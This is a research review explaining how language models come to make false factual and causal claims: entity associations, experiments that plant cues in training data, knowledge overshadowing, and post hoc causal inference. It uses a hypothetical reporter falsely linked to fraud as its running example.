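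The proof treats each correct answer as a random draw from all the possible ones. It also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often it is right. *Innovation* (2026) describes the same condition for an earlier version of the result. Training after pretraining can make a model less calibrated, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to a finished chatbot.

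For chatbots, Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better when the search fails. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) again blames both next-word prediction and tests that reward only accuracy.

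The arithmetic in the scoring argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much these tests influence a model's training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory includes two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but no experiment to separate them.

### Predictions for a name in the news

The theories disagree about whether heavy coverage protects someone like Keller. Kalai and colleagues' reasoning implies that coverage should help if the articles state her profession, because a model seldom gets frequently repeated facts wrong. A witness named in only one article would be at more risk. The reward for guessing explains why a chatbot would answer a question about that witness at all, but not why it would answer "fraud."

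In the theory of Hu and colleagues, each additional fraud story with Keller's byline can strengthen the shortcut, while the byline does little to teach the model that she is a reporter. But reporters' names constantly appear alongside crimes in court coverage, and Hu and colleagues expect models to learn the difference between reporting a crime and committing one from that coverage. Their theory gives no firm prediction for Keller without a count of how many of those articles state who did what.

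According to Tong and colleagues' formula, the risk also depends on the question. Suppose the fraud cue is 4 times as frequent as the reporting cue. "Who is Anna Keller?" might fit both cues equally well, and the wrong answer's share would be 80 percent. "Which trials has the reporter Anna Keller covered?" fits the reporting cue better, and if it fits 5 times better, that share drops to 44 percent. A researcher could test this on real reporters by varying only the question, but nobody can yet measure the fit in advance.

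Sun and colleagues' theory predicts that the same fragment will trigger the same accusation in many different questions. A denial might even make the accusation more likely, as the sentence about *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely. Part of a name could be enough, which might help explain how Bing merged Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Leon Battle. For the witness, this theory leads to a different prediction from PMI. No matter how high her PMI with "fraud" is, the model has little opportunity to learn the link from one article, though it would have more if that article were reprinted.

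None of these researchers tested reporters or witnesses. Everyone in ScientistQA has a Wikipedia page, but there may be no text that describes a local reporter's career. Without such text, the model may have no correct association to compete with the false one.

Tong and colleagues distinguish errors in which a misleading cue overrides knowledge the model has from errors in which the model lacks the knowledge, has firmly learned something false, or wavers between answers. Misleading cues accounted for 35 percent of the errors on ScientistQA but only 11 percent on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, where false knowledge accounted for 48 percent. If a model has learned from Keller's bylines that she is a fraudster, and nothing in its training text contradicts this, its error is one of false knowledge, and wording the question to fit reporting better may not correct it.

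## Experiments that plant an association in the training data

Hu and colleagues couldn't see the training text of the models they tested, so they had to infer which associations were strong. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), training collections are now so large that it is hard to estimate how common a particular fact is, even with full access to the data. Some researchers therefore write the training text themselves. They invent people, decide how strongly each name is associated with an attribute, and train a model on the result.

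Planting an association in the training data is the strongest way to test whether it causes errors. Researchers can train several models on collections of text that differ only in how strong the association is, so the association must be responsible for any consistent difference in the models' answers. In real news, by contrast, a name that often appears near "fraud" differs from other names in many other ways. Researchers also know every fact about a person they invented, so they can easily tell whether an answer is wrong. Such an experiment shows what errors an association can cause, but it can't identify the cause of a particular error by Copilot or Google.

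### Surnames that predict a birthplace

For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A program used 50 templates to write short biographies of 10,000 of them. For example, Gracie Tessa Howell was born in Camden, New Jersey, studies biomedical engineering and works at UnitedHealth Group. Wang and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about 5,000 of those 10,000 people.

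The researchers assigned each surname a value for an attribute, such as a birth city. With probability ρ, a person with that surname got the assigned value. Otherwise the program drew one at random from all possible values. At ρ = 0 the surname gives no information about the city, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicts the right city slightly more than nine times in ten. The biographies are accurate whatever ρ is, so the models never train on a false statement.

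To test error detectors, Wang and colleagues asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people in its training text, and of invented people whose names they had created by changing the real people's middle names. The model had no basis for any answer about the invented people. Three of the detectors used the probabilities the model gave to words, one used its attention (how strongly it relates the words of a text to one another), and one was a simple classifier trained on its internal state.

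At ρ = 0, some detectors separated the two groups well, although only a middle name had changed. Their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose, and most were no longer reliable at 0.9. At high ρ, the models' answers about strangers also matched the value assigned to the surname more often, which confirms that the models were using the planted cue. When a surname strongly suggests a city, the model can be as confident about a stranger as about someone in its training text.

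The detectors also failed when Wang and colleagues further trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on a mixture of web text and rewritten biographies. The cue does not have to be a name. In another experiment, they made questions about a person's profession tend to use one fixed wording. The perplexity-based detector had an almost perfect AUROC without this link, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

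### Refusing the wrong people

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" by giving it questions about unfamiliar people, each paired with that reply. Wang and colleagues made such examples 12 percent of the fine-tuning data. They then asked the model about 5,000 people who appeared in the training text and 5,000 who did not, whose names followed the same distribution.

As ρ rose, the models refused less often to answer questions about people who were not in the training data, and they gave fewer correct answers about people who were. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million. Accuracy fell almost entirely because the models often replied "I don't know" about people who had appeared in dozens of training biographies. They rarely gave wrong answers about people they had been trained on.

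The two failures probably have the same cause. A model must represent familiar and unfamiliar people differently to refuse at the right times, and a strong surname cue blurs that difference. Refusal training also hardly carried over from one attribute to another, so a model that had learned to refuse questions about strangers' birthplaces still answered questions about their employers. If chatbots behave the same way, training them to admit ignorance about birthdays would do little to make them admit it about criminal records.

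In this invented population, though, the surname is good evidence. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on it would usually be right for a new person from the same population. The test counts the guess as a hallucination only because the model has no information about that individual. Anna Keller, by contrast, committed none of the frauds in her articles, so a model that accuses her of fraud because her name is associated with the word will always be wrong. The surname study doesn't include a cue that is always misleading in this way.

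### Confidence in GPT-5 and other models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't set ρ for these models, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and compared the articles that mention the names in the question with those that mention the names in the answer:

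J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one)

Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by J. They report that in the groups with higher J, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often, even when the answers were wrong. The detectors they ran on GPT-OSS and Qwen3 also became less accurate as J rose, and in the highest group most did barely better than guessing. They could not run these detectors on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3 through the companies' interfaces, so the evidence for those two models covers only confidence and consistency.

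One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap J between "computer scientist" and the wrong society is 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right one. Adve's name also overlaps more with the wrong society (0.0006 versus 0.0002). Both overlaps therefore favoured the wrong answer, and only the other details in the question could have led the model to the right one.

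This evidence is weaker than that from the surname experiment because nobody controlled the associations. Ni and colleagues found that correct answers also tend to co-occur with the subject of the question, so some of the extra confidence may be justified. Questions with high and low J may also differ in difficulty.

### Why a model that generalises learns the cue

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler kind of model. Each person is a point on a sphere, and each answer is +1 or −1, which could stand for two cities. Within some regions of the sphere, 99 percent of people have the same answer. These regions represent surnames that predict a city. In the remaining region, each answer is a coin toss, so a model can only memorise the answers one by one. The best possible prediction for a new person is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 or −0.98 in the regions with a pattern, and 0 in the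 remaining region. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination when the size of the model's output falls below a threshold τ.

The proof concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts the answer for a point from the training examples around it. If each example influences only points very close to it, the model memorises every training answer and outputs almost zero for people absent from the training data. Guesses about these people are then trivial to detect, but the model has learned no patterns. If a penalty forces the predictions to vary smoothly, the model learns the patterns but smooths out the randomly assigned answers, including those it was trained on. The detector then flags facts from the training data and misses guesses about people absent from it.

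The main theorem covers models that do both, meaning that they fit every training example and still predict well for new ones. For a new person x in a region with a pattern, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average size of f(x) ≥ 0.98 − C / (δ · N^α)

Here f(x) is the model's output, N is the number of training examples, the average is over possible training sets, and C and α are positive constants. The last term shrinks as N grows, so with enough data the output for a stranger exceeds any fixed threshold below 0.98, which makes this kind of guess harder to detect.

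Wang and colleagues extend the result to language models because very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression under certain conditions. Real models may not meet those conditions. The theorem also covers only detectors that rely on the model's confidence, not those that check the answer against a document.

### Changing how often one fact appears

Tong and colleagues varied how often a model encounters a pairing, whereas the surname study varies how reliable a cue is. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote prompts that give a short biography of each person in a pair, then ask a question that only one of them fits. Both biographies also mention the same institution, either B or F, so the institution can't help answer the question.

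Before questioning the models, Tong and colleagues trained each one further on 40 sentences about each person. At the highest dose, 28 of the 40 sentences about the wrong person mentioned institution B and 2 mentioned F, while 28 of those about the right person mentioned F and 2 mentioned B. At a dose of zero, each institution appeared twice with each person. The remaining sentences stated neutral facts, so every person appeared equally often at every dose.

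For each prompt, the researchers calculated a margin m, which is the average log-probability per token of the wrong name minus that of the right name. The effect of the planted frequencies is the difference between the two versions of the prompt:

u = m(prompt with B) − m(prompt with F)

A positive u means the model leans further towards the wrong person when the prompt mentions the institution that often appeared with that person in training. The table gives the average of three training runs, the slope of a straight line through the five doses, and the lowest and highest slopes among the runs.

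| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Slope | Slopes of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.159 to 0.338 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.020 to 0.099 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 | 0.359 to 0.618 |

All nine runs had a positive slope, so a higher training frequency shifted the models towards the wrong person. When both names are four tokens long, replacing F with B at full dose multiplies the odds of the wrong name by about 9.5 in Ministral, 2.5 in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. A shift in odds doesn't necessarily change the answer, especially one as small as Llama's.

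Tong and colleagues say the size of the effect depends on the model but don't explain why. Random variation between runs is an unlikely cause, because the three ranges of slopes don't overlap. Model size can matter in such experiments. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) inserted facts into training text up to 10,000 times and found that retention declined beyond a certain number of repetitions, and that this number was lower for larger models. But the three models here all have about 3 billion parameters.

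A more likely reason is that the same training affected the models differently. Tong and colleagues used the same learning rate for each model and adjusted only the last four layers, which may play a different role in each. The models may also split the invented names into different numbers of tokens, which affects a per-token average. Llama might therefore have learned less from the sentences, rather than being better at ignoring an irrelevant institution. Testing how well each model retained the planted facts would help separate these explanations.

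### Strong links behind right answers

Tong and colleagues' comparison of scientists' descriptions found strong links behind right answers as well as wrong ones, so a strong link isn't in itself a warning sign. To measure how much an answer from Llama 3.1 8B depended on a single phrase, the researchers took ScientistQA questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge and replaced one phrase, such as an award, with the average of all the model's word representations. This moved the margin between the two names by an average of 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for right ones. Replacing unrelated phrases of the same length moved it by only 0.037 and 0.000, respectively. Right answers thus depended on individual phrases at least as much as wrong ones.

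The important thing about each phrase is which answer it supports. Tong and colleagues selected 91 questions that the model had got wrong and that contained two phrases supporting different answers. They then had the model answer each question ten times with one phrase, both phrases or neither blanked out. The table gives the percentage of right answers and, for comparison, the results for random phrases of the same length.

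| Phrase blanked out | Right answers | Random phrase instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | |
| The one supporting the wrong scientist | 52.4 | 38.0 |
| The one supporting the right scientist | 15.4 | 32.5 |
| Both | 25.9 | 27.7 |

Removing the misleading phrase helped, but removing both made the model perform worse than before. Errors can therefore come from a weak correct association as well as a strong false one.

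The link between a reporter's name and her occupation should prevent a model from falsely accusing her. In the scientists' descriptions, however, occupations had the weakest links to names. When the model had answered wrongly, a phrase about an award appeared 49 percentage points more often in descriptions of the scientist it described than in descriptions of the other scientist. For a phrase about an occupation, the difference was only 8 points, partly because many of the scientists share an occupation, as reporters do.

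### Knowledge overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how a common statement suppresses a rarer one with similar wording. Suppose a training text contains "Happy New Year" many times and "Happy Groundhog Day" a few times. Both phrases start with "Happy", and the next word determines the ending. Overshadowing occurs when a model ignores "Groundhog" and completes the phrase with "Year".

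To measure this, Zhang and colleagues divide the rate at which the model gives the common ending to the rare prompt by the rate at which it correctly gives that ending to the common prompt. They call the result the relative hallucination rate, R. They relate it to three quantities:

- **Popularity, P.** The number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- **Length, L.** The length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" rules out the country's leader, so L is 7.
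- **Size, S.** The number of parameters in the model.

They trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, so that nothing except these quantities could favour an answer. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and the models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. When they varied one quantity and kept the others fixed, the error rate followed a logarithmic law:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c), R(L) = β log(L / L_c), R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

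The Greek letters and the values with a subscript c are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, each doubling of popularity adds the same amount to the rate R. If R were 20 percent at a popularity of 5 and 30 percent at 10, it would be 40 percent at 20. The line has to flatten eventually, since a model can't give the common answer more than 100 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English to see whether the law could predict their error rates. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, and the error was to answer "Dubai" for the sixth. Other sets covered dates, gender, negation and logic. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0 percent of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50 percent.

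The predictions are accurate for a law fitted to random tokens, but the new datasets were also built with known ratios of common to rare statements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure popularity precisely in large, noisy collections of real text, so the law can't yet predict how often a chatbot will falsely accuse a particular reporter.

When asked the chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive, GPT-4o correctly answered zero, but it answered 50 percent when the prompt described the box at greater length. Similarly, mentioning Keller's profession in a single word of a long question might do little to prevent a false association.

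### Conflicting results on model size

Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. They suggest that these models compress their training text more efficiently and so merge rare statements into common ones, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues found that model size didn't affect the damage from surnames. Other research finds that larger models generally do better on factual questions. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that, in four model families, recall improves with model size and with the frequency of the topic. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size.

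These results are compatible because they concern different questions. A larger model may answer more questions about obscure people correctly overall, but still give the common answer when a rare fact and a common one are worded almost identically. Zhang and colleagues' datasets consist entirely of such pairs. For a reporter, the model's answer would depend on how often the training text states her profession and how closely the wording of those statements resembles that of the crime stories.

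### Amplifying the ignored word

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CoDA, changes how a program chooses words from a model's output and requires no further training. It hides one word of the prompt at a time and compares the probabilities for the next word with and without it. A score based on these comparisons identifies a word that the model has largely ignored. CoDA then rates each plausible next word y as follows:

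score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt with the ignored word hidden)

Zhang and colleagues report that a Qwen chatbot, when asked for a famous African machine learning researcher, answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose Bengio's probability is 0.30 with the word "African" in the prompt and 0.40 without it, while an African researcher's is 0.10 with it and 0.01 without it. The ordinary method picks Bengio. CoDA scores each name by the log of the first probability divided by the second. Bengio scores log 0.75, or −0.29, and the African researcher scores log 10, or 2.3, so CoDA picks the African researcher. To avoid absurd choices, it excludes words with less than 1 percent of the top word's probability.

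The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from two models with the ordinary method, which always picks the most probable word, and with CoDA.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, CoDA | Mistral 7B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a new ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Documents with a swapped name | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
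| Random-token statements | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains were large, but with CoDA the models still ignored the swapped name in a document nearly three times out of four. They lost little general ability. Llama's score fell from 75.6 to 73.8 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 42.7 to 41.2 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, but rose slightly on three other tests.

CoDA works when the prompt contains a correct clue that the model has neglected, but "Who is Anna Keller?" contains no such clue. If the program hid her name, the probability of "fraud" would drop. The formula would then raise the word's score because it depends specifically on her name, so CoDA could make this accusation more likely.

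### One text repeated many times

In all these experiments, the association appears in many different statements. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) instead describes experiments that each planted a single text. The researchers tested 1,320 texts separately, including each one in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight texts. One was a fanciful passage about hurricanes that linked the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this passage, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

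Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by how much the keyword's probability rises in prompts that share the planted text's theme but are otherwise unrelated to it. Before training, they measured the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the planted text. Priming tended to occur when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, with little priming above that threshold. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

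The witness whose only article ran in 40 newspapers is a similar case, because a model could train on the same text dozens of times. If the article connected an unlikely person with a crime, the model might mention the crime in answers about other people because the connection was surprising. This is speculation, since the keywords tested were colours, places, jobs and foods, not crimes. In pretraining, the 40 copies would also be scattered among trillions of other tokens instead of arriving in consecutive batches.

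### What invented biographies leave out

Wang and colleagues gave everyone in their training text the same number of biographies, and Tong and colleagues gave everyone 40 sentences. News coverage is far less even. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes web text as heavy-tailed, with a few facts appearing very often and most appearing rarely. Neither experiment shows what happens when a name with as little coverage as the witness's competes with a very common association.

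Each of Wang and colleagues' invented biographies also describes only one person, so a model can't confuse a reporter with a defendant in them, as Copilot did. The biographies state how the person relates to a city or an employer, whereas a byline doesn't state how the reporter relates to the events in the article. They also include no suspects who are later acquitted, so they can't show whether a model still links a person to an accusation after later articles correct it.

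Finally, news stories often imply more than they state, while a template such as "She works at UnitedHealth Group" does not. *BAIT* (2026), a test of how well models find passages that could bias a reader, gives the example of an article reporting that crime rose by 5 percent the day after a new mayor took office and blaming the mayor's policies. Even if the name, date and figure in such an article were all correct, the text would still teach a model to connect the mayor with the crimes.

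## How co-occurrence turns into a claim of cause

The article about the mayor and the rise in crime makes its causal claim explicitly, but much news writing gives only the order of two events and leaves readers to infer the connection. Many readers of the headline "Police arrest fund director after Keller report" will assume that Anna Keller's report led to the arrest, though the headline states only that the report came first.

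*Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes how people make sense of complex events by building stories of cause and effect. To explain a car accident, someone might connect the driver's actions, the road conditions and a mechanical fault. News articles supply events for such stories, but a headline rarely has room to explain whether one event led to another.

Writers also overstate causes outright. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a classifier on 81,132 conclusions from the abstracts of observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. The classifier found a causal claim in 31.0 percent of the conclusions, although such studies often can't establish a cause on their own.

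The annotators for *BAIT* found that 16 of 50 news articles contained passages that encourage readers to see an unsupported link between events. The articles came from a collection on contested subjects such as migration and COVID-19, so the share in ordinary news may be lower. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, were bad at locating these passages. Their average F1 was 0.18 even with ten annotated articles as examples, so a developer couldn't rely on them to find such passages in a news corpus.

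### The order of the words

*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can work out causes from text that never states them. The researchers invented 100 events with meaningless names like "event84", so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about real events. They then drew a graph, hidden from the model, of which events caused which. For each type of clue, a program wrote 40,000 short scenarios. Some gave only the order of events in time, some only whether events happened in the same place, and some only what would have happened without a particular event. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 36,000 scenarios of each type.

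They then took pairs in which X caused Y and compared the probabilities the model gave to three options: X caused Y, Y caused X, or neither caused the other. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option. Both kinds of training sentence give the same time order for the two events.

| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
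|---|---|---|
| "X happened before Y" | 92.59 | 1.85 |
| "Y happened after X" | 0 | 100 |

The model preferred whichever statement named the events in the order it had seen in training. After training on "X happened before Y", it preferred "X causes Y" to "Y causes X", but it also preferred "X is caused by Y" to "Y is caused by X". Joshi and colleagues describe this as inferring cause from the order of mention. The model may have learned only which name tends to follow which, since it followed the same order when the researchers replaced the causal verbs with vague phrases such as "is related to".

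The headline about the fund mentions the arrest before the report. A model that had learned only this order would assign a higher probability to "the arrest caused the report" than to "the report caused the arrest", although the arrest happened later.

The models with 13 and 70 billion parameters made the same error, but more varied training text reduced it. When only 10 percent of the training sentences named the events in the opposite order, the model relied on word order much less. In a smaller experiment with 4,500 scenarios, the error was greater for pairs that appeared more often.

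Ordinary text mentions causes before their effects more often than the reverse. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of text, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When cause and effect appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77 percent of the time. Training text will therefore contain both orders for a much-discussed subject like smoking, but it may contain only one for a local arrest if dozens of newspapers print the same agency headline.

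### After, therefore because of

Joshi and colleagues then mixed the two orders evenly, so word order was no longer a clue. The table shows which conclusions the 7-billion-parameter model could draw.

| What the training text states | Correct conclusion | Right answers (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85 | 50 |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5 | 33.3 |
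| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5 | 50 |

The model was fairly good at ruling out a cause based on time or place, but it did no better than guessing with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. Larger models improved on the last row but not on the third. This is a serious weakness for news, where a counterfactual often shows whether one event caused another. For example, if an article states that the police would have arrested the director without Keller's report, the report did not cause the arrest.

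The model also inferred from "X happened before Y" that X caused Y, an error known as the post hoc fallacy. When it had to choose between "X caused Y" and "X did not cause Y", it chose "X caused Y" in 71.29 percent of cases. In the test with three options, models of every size made this error more often than chance, and larger models made it more often than smaller ones.

In the fund's case, such a model would correctly rule out the arrest as the cause of the report, but it would then infer that the report caused the arrest, which the headline doesn't establish.

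All the pairs in this test were cause and effect in the hidden graph, so the causal claims that Joshi and colleagues count as the model's errors were true. They count as errors because the sentences gave only the order in time. A model that infers cause from order alone cannot tell a real cause from an event that merely came earlier.

Further fine-tuning reduced the fallacy. The researchers added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others, then tested the model on pairs of events that these statements didn't cover. The model now answered more often that there was no causal link. This answer was false for these pairs, but the test had no option for "the text doesn't say". When the supposed cause is a person's wrongdoing, wrongly denying a link does less harm than wrongly asserting one.

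### Stories that begin with the outcome

A model can also misread a cause that its input states clearly. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and other models on short stories built on chains of events. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which made a charity fundraiser possible. Human readers recovered the correct chain from 98 of 100 stories. GPT-4o did very well when a story told the causes first. It did much worse, especially on long stories, when the story began with the final effect, as news reports often do, and worked backwards.

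A model's existing knowledge can also override the story. For stories assembled from real sentences, accuracy was 90.9 percent when the causal link agreed with that knowledge and 52.1 percent when it conflicted with it. This resembles entity bias, except that the error comes from a learned link between two events instead of from a name. The models could usually extract the right links, though. When Yamin and colleagues had the model list every causal link in the story and took the answer from that list, accuracy on the conflicting cases was 93.2 percent.

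Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that the fault lies in next-word prediction itself. A language model calculates the probability of a text word by word, whereas a causal graph gives the probability of a set of events from their direct causes:

P(text) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

P(events) = Π P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ)

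Suppose rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, also knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. A language model still takes the word "rained" into account when it predicts the rest of the sentence.

The argument proves less than Wu and colleagues claim. The first formula holds for any text, so a model could satisfy it and still learn that the rain makes no further difference. Next-word training allows a model to learn causes but doesn't require it to.

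One study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on sentences stating causes, taken from Wikipedia, news and scientific text. Some models did markedly worse when the effect came first, especially if the sentence used a phrase like "gave rise to" instead of "because". GPT-4o tended to find a causal link whether or not there was one, while Falcon-40B tended to find none.

Some evidence about word order comes from 2026 models, though it concerns time rather than cause. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify which of two events in a story came first. GPT-6-Luna was right in 43.6 percent of cases when the events appeared in chronological order and 28.2 percent when they appeared in reverse. A Gemini model's accuracy fell from 45.0 to 21.4 percent. But the effect of reversal was not statistically significant after adjusting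 for the distance between the events and the type of relation, so other features of the reversed passages may explain the drop.

Shared vocabulary can mislead models, as order can. According to *CLEAR-3K* (2025), models are more likely to accept that one true statement explains another if the two share vocabulary. Larger models recognised more of the valid explanations but were also more easily misled by shared words. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) calls this kind of mistake "causal hallucination" and notes that it persists even in models fine-tuned on labelled examples. Articles about the same trial share much of their vocabulary, even when the events they describe have no causal connection.

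### Headlines about coincidences

Models also write news text. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) collected 100 research abstracts about correlations with no plausible causal link, such as the one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents. They told three models to act as journalists and write a catchy but honest headline for each abstract. Three of the researchers then sorted the headlines by whether they claimed a cause, a possible cause, a correlation or none of these.

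Causal claims appeared in 35 percent of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines and 34 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22 percent that an earlier study found in human-written press releases. One headline read "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power".

In a second version, the prompt stated that an experiment had found an unexpected causal relationship. All three models then claimed causes more often. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at 17 percent. Claude's rate stayed below the other two models' original rates.

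Some of these headlines are probably jokes, since the prompt asked for something catchy and the abstracts were playful. One abstract described a link between Will Smith's films and electricity in Kosovo as "shockingly electrifying". The results therefore don't establish that the models mistook a coincidence for a cause. But a false causal headline can mislead readers whatever the reason for it, and if a website publishes it, a later model may train on it.

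### A pill that makes no difference

In a second study, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, removed the need for a catchy answer. They gave the same three models lists of 20 to 100 patients, stating for each whether the patient had received a treatment and whether the patient had recovered. In all 1,000 lists, recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. The researchers illustrate this with the following counts:

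| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The usual measure of such a relationship is the difference between the two recovery rates:

P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0

The PMI is also zero, because 20 percent of the 200 patients both took the pill and recovered, which is exactly what chance predicts when 50 percent took the pill and 40 percent recovered. Only the raw count of 40 people who took the pill and got better might suggest a cause.

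The models rated how effective the treatment was, with 0 for no effect and 100 for total effectiveness. Carro and colleagues treated 0 as the correct answer. They ran every list ten times, with these results:

| Model | Average rating | Answers of 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.74 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.54 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.07 | 20.5 |

Medical knowledge doesn't explain the high ratings, since the models rated invented treatments slightly higher than real ones, if anything. The scale may have inflated the ratings, because the right answer was the lowest number and, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, models may avoid extreme numbers. A rating of 50 might also have meant uncertainty, although the instructions defined it as "quite effective". GPT-4o-Mini's average of almost 76 is harder to explain in either of these ways. The study had no human participants for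 comparison, but people often make the same mistake in similar experiments.

All three models are out of date, and there appears to be no published repeat of either study with 2026 models. Newer models may do much better, particularly on the pill problem, where a model that reasons step by step could calculate the two rates.

### The case for learning from frequency

This picture could be too bleak, because most of the causal statements that people often write may well be true. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* by searching two open training collections, Dolma (used to train OLMo) and ROOTS (used to train BLOOM). In Dolma, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times.

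The table gives their totals for Dolma. The relations come from six expert graphs on subjects such as medicine and Arctic sea ice, and from two large databases, ConceptNet and CauseNet. An exact match contains the full statement. A loose match needs only the first event, a causal verb and the second event, close together and in that order.

| Relations | Correct, exact | Incorrect, exact | Correct, loose | Incorrect, loose |
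|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six expert graphs | 28,812 | 1,127 | 809,614 | 11,302 |
| ConceptNet | 41,407 | 3,410 | 6,370,077 | 5,106,210 |
| CauseNet | 949,427 | 107,070 | 104,455,985 | 59,299,725 |

Across both collections, exact statements of the correct relation were on average about 12 times as common as incorrect ones. With loose matching, the ratio fell to 1.2 for ConceptNet and 1.8 for CauseNet, partly because loose matching miscounts some passages. If a passage mentions types of lung cancer and then lists smoking among "the causes of lung cancer", it is counted as a claim that lung cancer causes smoking.

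OLMo was generally more accurate on relations stated more often in its training text. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 0.95, depending on the test. These correlations are based on averages for groups of relations, so they hide the variation within each group.

Feng and colleagues also tested the effect directly by inventing 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each one into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times and fine-tuned OLMo on those documents. Accuracy rose with every increase in frequency. They then kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 that reversed or denied it. The more contrary statements they added, the less often OLMo answered "yes" when asked about the correct relation. Enough printed corrections might therefore weaken a false causal claim.

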